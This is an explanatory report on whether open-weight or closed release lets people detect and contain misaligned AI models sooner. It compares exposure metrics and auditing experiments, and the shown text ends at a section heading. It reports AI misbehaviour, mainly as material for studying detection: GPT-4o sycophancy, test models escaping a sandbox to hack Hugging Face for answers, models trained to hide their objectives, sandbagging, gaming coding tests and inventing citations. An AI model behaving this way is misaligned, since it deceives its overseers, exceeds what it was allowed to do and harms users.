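# Finding misalignment in open-weight AI models versus being able to recall closed ones

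## What are open and closed release, and what is claimed for each?

Once trained, a modern AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download, run and modify its weights. If it is closed, the developer keeps the weights, and other people can use the model only through a hosted service. Llama 4, from Meta, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are open-weight models. Anthropic's Claude models and most of OpenAI's GPT models are closed.

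The difference matters when a model already in use turns out to be misaligned, meaning its own behaviour departs from what its developer and users intend. People then have to notice the flaw and take the flawed version out of use. Defenders of open release say that outsiders with the weights will notice flaws that the developer misses or hides. Defenders of closed deployment say that a developer who runs the model can see what it does and switch it off. Both could be right, so it is hard to say which arrangement deals with a misaligned model sooner.

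### Downloading a model and calling one

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs next to nothing by comparison, but running them can be expensive. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculate that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $200,000 not counting the servers, while a small version of DeepSeek's R1 runs on a personal computer. Anyone running a downloaded copy needs nothing more from the developer, who gets no record of the prompts or answers and cannot alter the copy.

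A closed model instead runs on the developer's servers. The user's software sends a request over the network to an application programming interface (API) and gets back only the answer. Because every request passes through those servers, the developer can keep usage telemetry, which records how people use the model and how it responds. The developer can also block a user at any time, as Solaiman and colleagues point out, and can replace the model behind the API without notice. A fix can therefore reach every user at once, but an outside researcher may find that the model she tested last month is no longer available. She has black-box access, meaning she can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access means having the weights and the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes on the way to an answer.

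There is a good deal in between. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use to releases that include weights, data and code with no restrictions. For a flawed model already in use, the differences that count are these:

| Arrangement | Who can examine the weights | Who holds records of use | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | The developer | The developer | The developer, for everyone |
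| Open weights on the user's own machine | Anyone | The user, if anyone | The user |
| Open weights through a hosting provider | Anyone | The hosting provider | The hosting provider, on its own servers |
| Gated download | Anyone who accepts the terms | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy |

A hosting provider is a company that runs open-weight models on its own servers and sells access to them. Given the price of the hardware, a customer without a data centre is likely to use a large open-weight model this way, and to the customer it looks much like calling a closed one. The provider holds the telemetry and can switch the model off on its servers, but several providers may be serving the same model at once. Some developers, including DeepSeek, also sell hosted access to their own open-weight models and can see that part of the traffic. The public radio station WYSU (2026) therefore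 slightly overstated the problem when it said, in a report on the dangers of open-weight models, that the companies behind them "have no idea how they're being used".

With a gated download, the developer asks people to accept a licence, and sometimes to identify themselves, before they get the file. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that such terms can be hard to enforce. For example, Meta's licence forbade military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). Gating may let a developer know who took a copy, but not what happened to the copy afterwards.

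Most "open" releases leave out the training data, which is why careful writers call them "open-weight" rather than "open-source". Outsiders can run the model, inspect its internals and train it further, but as Özcan and colleagues explain, they cannot rebuild it from scratch. They may also have trouble tracing a flaw to the part of the training that produced it.

### Misalignment is a different problem from misuse

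Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as an AI system's tendency to use its abilities in ways that go against human intentions, values or norms. People who use these systems daily are familiar with examples of it.

One example is flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. A sycophantic model might call a poor business plan brilliant or agree with a user's delusion. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model. The new version flattered users heavily and in some cases encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the earlier version.

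The other is acting without permission. For example, an assistant asked to tidy a folder deletes files it was never told to touch, or a coding agent asked to make a test pass rewrites the test. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes a far more serious case that came to light in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two of its models in a sealed environment. The models found a way out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI had removed the models' guardrails for the exercise, so this was not ordinary use, but nobody had told the models to do this, and the behaviour came from them, not from a person with bad intentions.

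In misuse, by contrast, a person wants to do harm and the model helps. Most of the public argument about open weights concerns misuse. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the danger of open release as a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (lead writers Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev) frames the policy problem the same way. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander separates misuse from misalignment and finds misuse more troubling. He argues that closed models are about six months ahead, which would leave time to prepare if an open model turned out to be dangerous by itself.

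Arguments about misuse apply only partly to misalignment. A criminal who has stripped the safeguards from a model wants to keep that copy, and no announcement will persuade him to delete it. A hospital or a software firm running a model that flatters its users or deletes their files would usually be glad to hear about the flaw and move to a better version. People who refuse to give up a flawed model, the main concern in the misuse debate, therefore matter less here. But in both cases, there is no central record of an open-weight model's use and no way to push out a fix. Bengio and colleagues add that companies building on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, and that its developer cannot guarantee that they will install an update.

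The line between misuse and misalignment is not always clear. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own data), and standard tests often failed to detect this. They classify it as "unintended misuse". Since nobody intended the resulting behaviour, it belongs with misalignment, specifically that of a derivative model (one made by altering an open-weight model).

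### The two claims at full strength

Suppose a developer trains a model with a flaw that its own tests miss. If the model is closed, outsiders can only send prompts and read answers, and the developer sets the terms of access and may change the version. The developer also has commercial reasons to avoid searching thoroughly for flaws or to keep quiet about those it finds. If the developer publishes the weights, a university group can run the same version ten thousand times, read its activations, retrain it to see whether hidden flaws appear, and publish the results without asking anyone. AISI confirms that certain kinds of safety research, including some of its own, require the weights. It also lists as a benefit that providers cannot change or retire an open-weight model that people depend on. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) includes easier detection of flaws among the advantages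 of open release. A year later, Bengio and colleagues wrote more cautiously that a wider pool of people studying a model makes it more likely, but does not guarantee, that somebody will identify a harmful flaw.

The case for hosting a model is that the company has records of even rare flaws and can act on them. Suppose a flaw shows up once in 100,000 conversations (the numbers are only an illustration). A company hosting ten million conversations a day records about a hundred instances daily, while an outsider who tries 10,000 prompts has roughly a one in ten chance of seeing the flaw at all. The company may not read those hundred conversations, but if it does, it can act on what it finds. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. OpenAI could undo the flattering GPT-4o update, but it could not have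 undone the release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. The comparison is only about reversibility; the paper does not suggest that gpt-oss-120b had a comparable flaw.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

Both claims were discussed publicly in the summer of 2026, when the White House was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, many of which American companies use. On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on Microsoft's website. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fortune*, counted 25 signatories on the first day, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 2 August the software developer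 Simon Willison had counted 235 names, in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

Most of the letter is about economics, including cheaper access, competition and customers who do not want to depend on one supplier. In the two paragraphs on safety, Microsoft and its co-signatories argue that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", whereas a broad community can examine an open-weight model, find its vulnerabilities and improve it. They also concede the main opposing point, that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They never mention alignment, and they offer no evidence on how often outsiders have found flaws this way.

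Anthropic responded within days in a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main worry was authoritarian governments building the most powerful AI, whether or not its weights were open. His second was cyberattacks, biological attacks and "serious alignment problems". He thought open-weight models were potentially riskier in this second area because guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to them and nobody can withdraw the weights after release. He proposed mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

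Amodei agreed with much of the letter but disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He did not address the signatories' remark about closed models failing undetected, and they did not deny that a hosted model is easier to withdraw. Each side emphasized an advantage of the kind of release that suits its business. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. Amodei's remedy is testing before release, which does not settle what happens when the tests miss a flaw.

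### Why both can be true

Many researchers accept both claims. Casper and colleagues write that open-weight models allow more open research and testing, but also that they spread irreversibly and escape central monitoring. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk on the same work, Casper said that the benefit to safety research and to the spread of power was hard to overstate, then listed the problems. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which is otherwise wary of open release, makes a similar pair of claims. This agreement is somewhat narrower than it looks, since Casper, Mindermann and Yoshua Bengio all worked on the open-problems paper, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the Singapore Consensus. Still, the signatories' own concession also suggests agreement.

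The two claims are compatible because they concern different events. The case for open weights is mainly about discovery, or how soon somebody learns that the model is flawed, while the case for closed deployment is mainly about response, or how soon people stop using the flawed version once somebody knows. An arrangement can be quick at one and slow at the other, but the total delay is what matters to the people exposed to the flaw. If outsiders find a flaw in an open-weight model in the first month and copies stay in heavy use for two years, the early discovery has done little to protect people. A developer's ability to withdraw a closed model helps just as little during the months when nobody at the company knows there is a reason to use it.

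The split is only approximate. Telemetry also helps find flaws, and only the host has it, so the comparison at the discovery stage is between outsiders with the weights and insiders with the records. A hosting provider can respond to a flawed open-weight model by removing it from its own servers without anyone's permission. Outsiders can also sometimes find flaws without the weights. According to Casper and colleagues, evaluation from outside OpenAI identified the flattery in GPT-4o, a closed model, and OpenAI then withdrew the update.

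## How can the time from flaw to containment be measured?

To compare open and closed release, discovery and response have to go on the same clock. The clock starts when a flawed version goes into use and stops at containment, when use of that version has fallen below a stated level. Four stages fill the time between:

- Discovery (D) ends when somebody first notices the flaw.
- Confirmation (C) ends when people able to fix the model have reproduced the behaviour and accept that the model is at fault.
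- Decision (A, for action) ends when they have chosen a remedy and made it available.
- Remedy (R) ends when the remedy has reached enough of the copies in use.

The total time is T = D + C + A + R. Each stage is measured from the end of the previous one, so the four add up to the total even if a developer starts drafting a fix before it has finished confirming the flaw.

With a closed model, one company handles everything after discovery. With an open-weight model, anyone with the weights can confirm the flaw, and the developer or an outsider can publish a corrected version. Every person or company running a copy then has to hear about the corrected version and decide whether to switch, so R can include thousands of separate decisions.

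Confirmation can also be slow, though most of the public argument concerns D and R. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. The forms had from 7 to 53 fields. Developers said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, the version, how the user reached it and where, but of these, most forms ask only for the model's name. Someone who finds a flaw in several companies' models has to report it to each company separately.

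Faster discovery may also lengthen the later stages. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) makes this argument about security flaws in ordinary software. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 searched the code of the Firefox browser, it produced 112 reports, of which 22 were genuine vulnerabilities, so reviewers had about five reports to check for each real flaw. As AI makes reports easier to produce, reviewers' time becomes the bottleneck.

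That has not happened everywhere. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines flaws from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organizations a model to search for vulnerabilities. Linux distributions such as Debian and Ubuntu, which had no access to the model, still shipped fixes in a median of one day. According to the paper, there may be a backlog of undisclosed flaws. A report of misalignment is probably harder to check than either kind, because there may be no crash to reproduce, only a judgement that the model flatters people too much.

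### Copies that nobody replaces

Suppose nine in ten users of a flawed open-weight model replace it within a month and the rest never do. R is less than a month if containment means use below 20%, but R and T are both infinite if it means use below 5%. Neither result is much help in estimating how much the flawed version was used.

Exposure measures that directly. Let u(t) be use of the flawed version on day t, as a share of its full use, and let H be the horizon, the number of days over which to count. Then

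E = ∫ u(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = H.

Exposure is the area under the curve of use over time, measured in days of full use. Ten days at full use and 100 days at a tenth of full use both give an exposure of 10.

Security analysts already have a version of this measure. *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, a report by the security software company Qualys, multiplies the number of vulnerable machines by the days each stays vulnerable to get "exposure-days". A company with 400 vulnerable machines has 400 exposure-days if it fixes them all after one day, and 40,000 if it fixes them all after 100 days. One of the report's examples is Follina, a Microsoft flaw that attackers could trigger with a Word document. The average affected organization had about 400 vulnerable machines and collected about 33,000 exposure-days. About 36% of these came in the 30 days before public disclosure, when attackers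 were using the flaw and defenders did not know about it. Only 19% came during the three weeks of busy patching that followed. Another 44% came after the typical organization had finished patching, from machines that were still vulnerable.

Anyone using the formula for an AI model has to choose the horizon beforehand, and the choice matters a great deal when some copies stay in use indefinitely. Derivative models should count if they still have the flaw. Because u(t) is a share, it doesn't reflect the number of users. Full use of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users for 72 days is far more exposure than 140 days of a model with a few thousand. Comparing two real models would therefore mean multiplying by the number of conversations or users. It would also help to know how much harm the flaw does per conversation, which exposure doesn't measure.

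### A worked example

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Two models have the same flaw and equally heavy use, and the horizon is one year.

In the open case, somebody finds the flaw on day 20. Confirming it and publishing a fix takes 10 days, so the flawed version gets 30 days of full use. People then start to switch. A tenth of the use never moves, and the other nine tenths falls by half every 60 days:

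u(t) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 2^(−(t − 30)/60), for t after day 30.

Over the remaining 335 days, the tenth that never moves adds 0.1 × 335 = 33.5 days. The other nine-tenths, which halves every 60 days, adds 0.9 × (60/ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−335/60)) = 76.3 days. With the first 30 days included, total exposure is 30 + 33.5 + 76.3, or about 140 days.

In the closed case, the developer finds the flaw on day 60, 40 days later than in the open case. It takes 10 days to confirm the flaw and decide what to do, then 2 days to roll back to an earlier version. Counting the rollback as full use, exposure is 72 days, about half as much as in the open case.

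The closed developer's later stages take 12 days, so it loses its lead over the open case if it finds the flaw after about day 128. It can also lose the lead by deciding slowly. Suppose the 10 days were 5 to confirm the flaw and 5 to decide. If the decision took 180 days instead, perhaps because the flawed version is popular, exposure would rise to 60 + 5 + 180 + 2 = 247 days.

| Scenario | Full use before a remedy is available | Added while the remedy spreads | Exposure over one year |
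|---|---|---|---|
| Open, discovery on day 20 | 30 | 110 | 140 |
| Closed, discovery on day 60 | 70 | 2 | 72 |
| Closed, discovery on day 128 | 138 | 2 | 140 |
| Closed, discovery on day 60, 180 days to decide | 245 | 2 | 247 |

Even if outsiders found the open model's flaw on the day of release, exposure would still be about 122 days, compared with the closed developer's 72, because most of it builds up after the fix is out. Matching 72 days without finding the flaw sooner would require the users who are willing to switch to do so with a half-life of about six and a half days instead of 60.

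The example also shows how much T depends on the chosen level. Use of the open-weight model drops below half on about day 100 and below a fifth on about day 220, but never below a twentieth. Use of the closed model drops below all three levels on day 72.

Exposure depends on the time horizon. Over 60 days, the open model has slightly less exposure than the closed one, 56 days against 60, because the closed developer has only just found the flaw. Over two years, the open figure grows to 178 days, while the closed one levels off at 72. A short horizon suits a flaw that does its damage quickly or a model that people will soon stop using. A longer horizon makes more sense for a model built into hospital software.

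### When several people are looking

Opening the weights adds people who might find a flaw. If the developer finds flaws at a constant rate a, so that the chance of success each day doesn't depend on how long the search has gone on, the probability that it has found nothing by day t is e^(−at). If outsiders search independently at a constant rate b, the same probability for them is e^(−bt). The probability that nobody has found anything is the product, e^(−(a+b)t), so the mean time to first discovery is 1/(a + b), compared with 1/a for the developer alone.

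For example, if a developer would take 60 days on average and outsiders would take 30, together they would take 1/(1/60 + 1/30) = 20 days. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), which models the benefits and harms of releasing weights, uses the same rule to calculate how long an adversary needs to get a substitute for a withheld model when theft, leaks and rival releases are all possible routes.

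However, the developer's rate of discovery may fall when it releases the weights, because it no longer sees most of the use. Suppose it would now need 120 days on its own. If outsiders alone would take 30 days, the average is 24 days, still much better than 60. If they would take 300 days, the average is about 86, so release has slowed discovery. Outsiders can already find some flaws in a closed model by prompting it, so release speeds up discovery only if it raises their rate by more than it lowers the developer's.

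The assumption of independence is a more serious difficulty. Commey notes that it rules out common shocks, which are events that affect every route at once. In the search for flaws, the equivalent is a blind spot that all the searchers share. If ten research groups each need 200 days on average, the formula gives 20 days for all of them together. But if they all rely on the same test, and one flaw in five never shows up on it, the average wait over a year is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 365 = 89 days, counting an undiscovered flaw as a full year. With a hundred groups, the formula gives 2 days, but the average wait is still about 75 because the added groups miss the same flaws.

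*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) defines the problem more formally, for a system with a number of monitors that each have a normal range of readings. If a failure leaves every reading in its normal range, the expected time to detection is infinite until somebody adds a new kind of monitor, a person reads the outputs, or the harm becomes visible some other way.

One of Bajaj's cases involves TRL, an open-source library for training language models. A one-line mistake corrupted the training calculations while the usual measure of progress kept improving. Anyone could have read the code, but the mistake was found only when a contributor compared the code with DeepSeek's published specification. Bajaj also cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while the variety of its answers fell by a factor of 6.5, so having more people measure accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

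The formula therefore works best when searchers use different methods. A developer reading usage records and an outsider examining activations are more likely to be independent than two outsiders running the same benchmark. Even then, both may miss a behaviour that neither thought to look for.

### What incident responders measure

People who respond to computer break-ins have timed similar stages for years. Mandiant's *Using Metrics to Mature Incident Response Capabilities* (2014) divides an incident into dwell time, from the break-in until the right people have been told, and containment time, from collecting evidence to the remedy. It splits these into eight steps, such as detecting the intrusion, analyzing it and identifying the affected machines. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, uses the broader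 headings of detection, response and recovery.

The fit with D, C, A and R is loose. Dwell time covers discovery and part of confirmation, but Mandiant puts validation under containment. Decision is part of "react" rather than a separate step, presumably because the company that finds an intruder also owns the machines and wants the intruder out. With AI models, the finder, the developer and the company running the model may be three different parties, and the developer may have reasons to keep a flawed version in use.

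Response times are usually summarized as averages. Mandiant's sample formula for time to detect divides the total hours for all incidents by the number of incidents. TechTarget's *10 important incident response metrics and how to use them* describes mean time to contain as the most important measure of speed. Time to remediate usually runs until the fix is in place, but Mandiant lets organizations choose whether "remediation" means stopping the threat or fully restoring service, so two companies can report time to remediate and be measuring different things.

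An average of this kind includes only detected incidents and, for remediation, only those already fixed. Qualys accounts for unfixed cases with survival analysis, which follows every vulnerable machine from the start and records the share still unfixed at each date. Its data cover security flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as already under attack. Between the 2024 and 2025 reporting years, the average time from listing to fix fell slightly, from 37.6 to 36.5 days, but the share still unfixed after 28 days rose from 27% to 35%, and the share after a year from 5.1% to 9.0%. Joining the published points with straight lines gives an exposure of roughly 51 days per flaw and machine in 2024 and 70 in 2025, an increase of more than a third.

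Writing for Qualys, Abbasi (2026) blames volume in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, since the number of cases grew by 78% in a year while the median time from detection to fix stayed at 9 days. The results also depend on what is counted. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), to which Qualys contributed data, gives a median of 43 days to full resolution and says that organizations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws. Qualys, which counts each flaw on each machine separately, finds that 91% were closed. If an organization patches a flaw on 99 of 100 machines, Qualys counts 99 closed cases, but Verizon does not count the flaw as fully fixed.

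These figures give a rough check on the worked example. If users of the flawed open-weight model switched as quickly as organizations patched in 2025, its exposure would be about 97 days instead of 140, still more than the closed model's 72. But those organizations were patching flaws that criminals were already exploiting, and people may well be slower to replace a chatbot that flatters them.

### What has been measured for AI models

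Bajaj collected 36 public incidents and found a median detection time of 72 hours. In 53% of them, no alarm went off, and people learned of the problem through complaints, audits or manual checks. Bajaj elsewhere says such silent failures take weeks or months to discover, but if more than half of the incidents took that long, the median could not be three days. The sample also includes failures that have little to do with misalignment, such as those of the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software. And it can include only failures that somebody eventually noticed, which makes discovery look quicker than it is.

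Measuring the time to discovery also requires knowing when the flawed version went into use. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that GPT-4o kept the same name throughout the flattery episode of April 2025. Researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not tell whether their results still applied. OpenAI could presumably tell the versions apart, but outsiders had no reliable way to.

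Confirmation and decision times are mostly missing. Longpre and colleagues describe what slows reports down but don't measure the delays, and developers' accounts of withdrawals give dates for only a few cases. Software security offers a possible model for a better record. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes flaws on to software vendors, records when it reported each one and publishes an advisory once a fix has shipped. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* uses the time between report and advisory to measure how long vendors take. A similar log for AI flaws would give C + A but not R, because users may not have installed a fix that has shipped.

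More data exists on how long models stay in use, but it covers models in general, not flawed ones specifically. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep a version available for a median of 16 months, but customers leave much sooner. A typical version's share of revenue falls to half its peak 2.3 months after release, to a tenth after 5.5 months and to a hundredth after a year.

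This weakens the worked example's assumption that use stays at its full level until somebody acts. If use started at its peak and then fell as the revenue figures did, a closed version that nobody withdrew would get the equivalent of roughly 90 days of full use in its first year, more than half of it in the first ten weeks. The developer who took 180 days to decide would then do much less damage than the 247 days suggest, provided that the newer version did not have the same flaw. Revenue share is only a stand-in for use, but the figures suggest that discovery in the first weeks matters more than the example implies.

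For open-weight models, the most common measures are downloads and derivative models. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) tracks running totals of both and finds that downloads of DeepSeek's models level off after several weeks. A running total never falls, so it can't show when people stop using a model. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) comes closer to showing this by defining a model's lifespan as the time its use stays above half its peak. It measures use through scientific papers, which leaves out companies and private users.

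*Ollama in the Wild* (2026) observed running copies of open-weight models for 362 days through internet-reachable installations of Ollama, a program for running such models on one's own hardware. A model name counted as visible if at least one machine reported it. The median name was visible for 18 days, but several, including those for Llama 3 and Mistral, were visible on 360 days. These figures show that some copies persist, but not how many people use them. They also exclude installations closed to the internet.

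Calculating u(t) itself takes the logs of everyone running the model, and nobody has those for copies on private machines.

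## Does access to the weights help outsiders find misalignment?

The main argument for open release at the discovery stage is that outsiders can find more misalignment with the weights than by sending prompts. Until 2025, people based their arguments about this mostly on the history of the field and lists of methods that need weights. Researchers have since tested it by planting flaws in models and seeing which auditors find them. Access to the weights helps in some of these experiments, more often because auditors can control exactly what goes into the model than because they can look inside it.

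### The early case for access

Some defenders of open release argued in 2023 that alignment research depends on it. They said progress comes mainly from experiments on real models, and the largest AI companies had perhaps 50 people each working on alignment and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Universities and hobbyists could supply far more people and a wider variety of ideas. If companies had stopped releasing large language models in 2019, they argued, outsiders would have had little to study beyond BERT, an early Google model, and would have missed most of what researchers later learned from GPT-2 and Llama.

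This has held up well as a point about research. Much of the later work on auditing uses Llama, Qwen or Gemma, which are all open-weight. But closed models get some of the benefit too, because a method developed on one model can find flaws in another. The developer of a closed model can take a tool that outsiders built on Llama and run it on its own models.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that an auditor who can only send prompts has to guess which of a vast number of possible inputs to try. She can show that a flaw exists by triggering it, but she can't rule one out with any finite number of prompts. With the weights, she can also calculate gradients, which show how to change an input to make a chosen output more likely, and fine-tune the model to see whether a suppressed behaviour comes back.

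An outsider with the weights can also read the model's activations. Suppose she wants to know whether the model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. Comparing sample answers would give her some idea, but she would have stronger evidence that the model wasn't tailoring its answers if no classifier could predict the user's politics from the activations.

Much of the paper's evidence comes from attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, and many of the examples involve image classifiers. Gradients are harder to use on text, and Casper and colleagues acknowledged that black-box attacks on language models could be competitive with white-box ones. White-box attacks also tend to produce prompts that look like gibberish. These matter for misuse, but a model that misbehaves only when given gibberish is unlikely to cause ordinary users much trouble.

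*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) took a more favourable view of black-box access, treating it as the minimum for an informative audit. AI systems are easy to query repeatedly, and their answers show how they would behave in practice. Findings about a system's internals are less certain to show this. The paper did not settle when an auditor needs more than black-box access.

### A game with a known answer

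In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a more direct test called an auditing game. They trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The model had learned to exploit supposed errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. As a result, it picked up dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. To win, a team had to identify the single motive behind these habits, which the model had also learned to conceal.

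*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded and that the fourth, which had only API access, failed. This is limited evidence that access to the weights helps, because only one team failed and it also lacked the training data.

Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game, which let it run the game many times. An agent that could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the figure to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that the interpretability tools had worked by helping the auditor trace the odd behaviour to the training data. Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually doesn't have that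 data, so the early results are weak evidence of how much the weights alone help.

A newer method depends less on access to the training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. The better the second copy does, the more information the description must contain. Agents given these descriptions beat the baselines on an automated auditing test, and could succeed without seeing the training data. This is probably the best evidence from the auditing experiments that looking inside a model helps. Training two extra copies of a large model is expensive, but the researchers have released trained copies for some popular open models.

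Auditors have done less well in other games. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), they had to identify models that deliberately underperform on tests. Sheshadri and colleagues note that black-box access was not enough. Several white-box methods looked promising, but only after the organizers had revealed which models were underperforming. According to the paper, success with hindsight is not strong evidence that the auditors would have won. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025) found that auditors comparing two language models needed hints about the kind of flaw to look for. With a hint, they could make progress using either black-box or open-weight methods.

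### AuditBench

One model and four teams are too few to compare methods. AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026, has 56 models and an AI investigator that can examine each of them repeatedly. The models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some constantly flatter the user. Others invent citations about AI safety, subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, or write code that passes a test without solving the problem.

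The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one set of models on 3,000 conversations demonstrating the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other set on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown it. They then trained each model not to admit the behaviour when asked. The milder version of this training used answers with the admissions edited out, and the stronger version also penalized the original admissions. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

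The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. It could write up to 25,000 tokens (pieces of words) before submitting ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. It examined every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations.

In every set, the investigator could chat with the model and write its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One set added nothing else. Three others changed the form of the prompt:

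- With prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer and the model has to carry on from there.
- With user sampling, the model writes what the user might say instead of the assistant's reply.
- With text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text, without any of the formatting that marks it as a chat.

By themselves, these three tools did no better than chat. But Sheshadri and colleagues built "scaffolded" versions, in which a second AI model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returns all the answers. The scaffolded versions were the three best tools in the experiment.

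| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success across all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The experiment used five white-box tools. Two steered the model by altering its activations while it wrote. The other three turned activations into a list of labelled features, the words ranked most likely partway through the model's computation, or a description written by another model. On document-trained models with the milder concealment training, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On demonstration-trained models with the same concealment training, success stayed at about 34%.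 After the stronger concealment training, investigators with white-box tools did worse than those with chat alone, by 3.5 percentage points on the document-trained models and 3.8 on the demonstration-trained ones.

On the document-trained models, the stronger concealment training eliminated the white-box tools' advantage, while scaffolded text completion fell only from 86.6% to 82.6%. This is surprising because the training used only prompts and prefilled answers, so one would expect it to weaken tools that also rely on those and leave the activations informative.

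How the researchers had trained a model affected success about as much as the tools did. Average success across tools was 51.3% on document-trained models with milder concealment, the easiest group, and 22.2% on demonstration-trained models with stronger concealment, the hardest. In the hardest group, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 percentage points.

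The averages also hide large differences between behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. On the easiest version of this model, chat alone found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. The list of labelled features raised that to 8, the written descriptions of activations to 14, and scaffolded prefilling to 15. So white-box tools sometimes work very well, though scaffolded prefilling, a black-box tool, worked slightly better here.

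An outsider with only chat access could run more investigations cheaply, but would still have to work out which guesses are right. Sixteen runs produce 160 guesses, perhaps one of them right, and a real auditor has no answer key to check them against. With a tool that succeeds in 15 runs out of 16, the right guess recurs across runs and is easier to pick out. A better tool would therefore probably speed up confirmation as well as discovery.

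The white-box tools' poor results may be partly the investigator's fault. On the model that cheats on tests, the feature list mentioned the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong clue, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, which misled the investigator. Black-box tools had similar problems, though. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never used it.

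A better investigator would probably find more with the same access. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Haiku 4.5 to audit other models until it matched the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 on their tests, and the improvement carried over to AuditBench models. So the AuditBench percentages are best read as a comparison of tools used by one fairly weak investigator.

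### Black-box tools that an API may not offer

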